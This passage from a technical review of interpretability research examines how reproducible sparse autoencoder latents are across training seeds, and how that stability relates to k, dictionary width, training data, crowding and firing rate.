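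However, k also rose from 32 to 128 between the last two rows. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared, so the return is not good evidence that width has an effect. The control does support another part of their explanation, that parents disappear because the limit on active latents is too strict. They also tested geographical and biological hierarchies, and general and specific latents both did best on average at the two largest sizes, which again had the largest k.

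However, retraining the Gemini dictionaries with k raised to 128 lowered persistence at all three sizes, although the same change slightly raised persistence for Nemotron at 32,768 latents. With language models, larger values of k also reduced agreement between seeds. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, where d is 512. About 64 percent of latents were stable across three seeds at k = 64, but only 3 percent were at k = 256. When k is 256, it is half of d, so many different sets of latents can reconstruct a vector well. Most of the dictionary was also almost inactive at this setting, but even among the latents that fired often enough to measure, only about 16 percent were stable.

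### Unstable latents and the subspaces they span

When a latent does not reappear in a new autoencoder, the autoencoder may have missed the part of the activations that the latent represented, or it may have divided that part into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation.

A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one autoencoder worked about as well on autoencoders with different seeds. Unstable latents therefore occupy a region of activation space that stays similar from seed to seed. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one autoencoder also accounted for most of the variation among the unstable latents of another.

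This region is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills evenly, was 59 to 65 percent of d, compared with 80 percent for the stable latents. Part of the difference may be because there were about five times as many stable latents as unstable ones, and a smaller set of directions fills a space less evenly even when the directions are random. The transfer between seeds is better evidence of shared structure than the difference in rank.

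Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from a dictionary they knew was only partly identifiable. In a space of 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in general directions and another 20 in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so sparsity can't determine a unique code for combinations of these 20 features. Autoencoders found the 80 general features with almost every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different seeds recovered similar subspaces for them. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but the team doesn't claim that it explains all the unstable latents in real models.

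Unstable latents also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off sets of stable latents and sets of unstable ones four times as large. On average, the unstable sets fired about 1.6 times as often in total, yet removing them did far less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. But when the team built a dictionary from the most reproducible latents of many runs and trained it briefly, some of those latents moved toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions also help with reconstruction.

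#### Crowded latents are more stable

Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict whether a latent is stable without training a second autoencoder. The best single predictor was crowding, measured as a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82 percent of the time. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because there seem to be more ways to divide a crowded region.

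Crowded latents might pass the matching test only because a similar direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations on the same tokens. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. Agreement was highest for the most crowded latents, so the matches are real counterparts and not just neighbours.

This result fits poorly with the idea that unstable latents are mostly arbitrary pieces of finely tiled manifolds, since such pieces should be both crowded and unstable. Some manifolds could still have stable pieces if their values cluster at fixed points, like the seven weekdays. The result is compatible with the reproducible subspaces, because directions can lie in a shared subspace of several hundred dimensions without being close to one another.

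### How much more data helps

More training data makes latents more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. It uses Paulo and Belrose's strict standard, which counts two latents as a match only if both their encoder and decoder directions agree.

| Training tokens for Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
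|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings picked the same partner for 67 percent of BatchTopK latents, so most latents already had a recognisable partner, though their directions were not yet close. Good reconstruction needs far less data than stable latents do, so it does not show that an autoencoder has settled on its latents.

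Some of this agreement may come from shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. The figures may therefore overstate how well autoencoders with different seeds would agree.

The paper also proves that two autoencoders will find the same features given enough data, if training finds the best possible solution and all the best solutions use the same directions. More data can't help if different dictionaries are equally good. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion tokens, while the share of stable latents was still rising slowly.

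### Whether rare latents are less stable

Rare latents are less stable on average, but a latent's firing rate only weakly predicts its stability. In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents reappeared with every seed and the least frequent with none, but between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. Lim and colleagues found that a stable latent fired more often than an unstable one only 61 percent of the time on Pythia 70M, and that firing rate did not predict stability on GPT-2 small.

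The relationship looks much stronger in the embedding experiments, where Peng and colleagues predicted persistence from frequency with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in their three largest dictionaries. But they counted an activation only if it was stronger than the median for the whole dictionary, so their measure combines how often a latent fires with how strongly. Lim and colleagues found that average strength predicted stability much better than firing rate did, which may explain the stronger relationship in the embedding experiments.

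None of these experiments covers very rare latents. The average unstable latent in GPT-2 fires about once in 560 tokens, while the average live latent in the largest Claude autoencoder fires at most once in 39,000 tokens. No comparable test across seeds exists for dictionaries with millions of latents.

If activations combine a few features from a very large set, the instability of latents in GPT-2 is better explained by limited room in the dictionary than by a shortage of examples. Many features would reduce the loss by similar amounts, and the seed would determine which of them fill the last places. Many unstable latents responded to word fragments such as "Tor", "wr" or "Tro", which are plausible candidates for those places, and swapping one for another would hardly change the loss. A shortage of examples would make the rarest latents the least stable, but it can't be the main cause in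 GPT-2. The instability remained with 10 billion tokens, which give a latent that fires on 0.18 percent of them about 18 million examples. If limited room is the cause, the unstable latents from many small autoencoders should all appear together in a sufficiently wide one.

If features are multi-dimensional, latents could be unstable because autoencoders divide the same curves and surfaces in different ways. The reproducible subspaces fit this explanation, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not show that activations within them form curves or surfaces. The stability of crowded latents counts against this explanation.

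If activations are part sparse and part dense, that may explain why firing rate predicts stability so poorly. Dense latents fire often, but their individual directions change with the seed, so some of the frequent but unshared latents that Paulo and Belrose found could be dense.

Some latents could be stable without being features of the network. The experiment with random weights shows that stability depends on something the network learned, but that could be clusters of similar activation vectors, which other methods might find just as reliably. Peng and colleagues did not measure how well the centres of K-means clusters match across seeds and datasets. If the centres matched as well as the latents do, the agreement between autoencoders would be little evidence that activations are sums of a few features.
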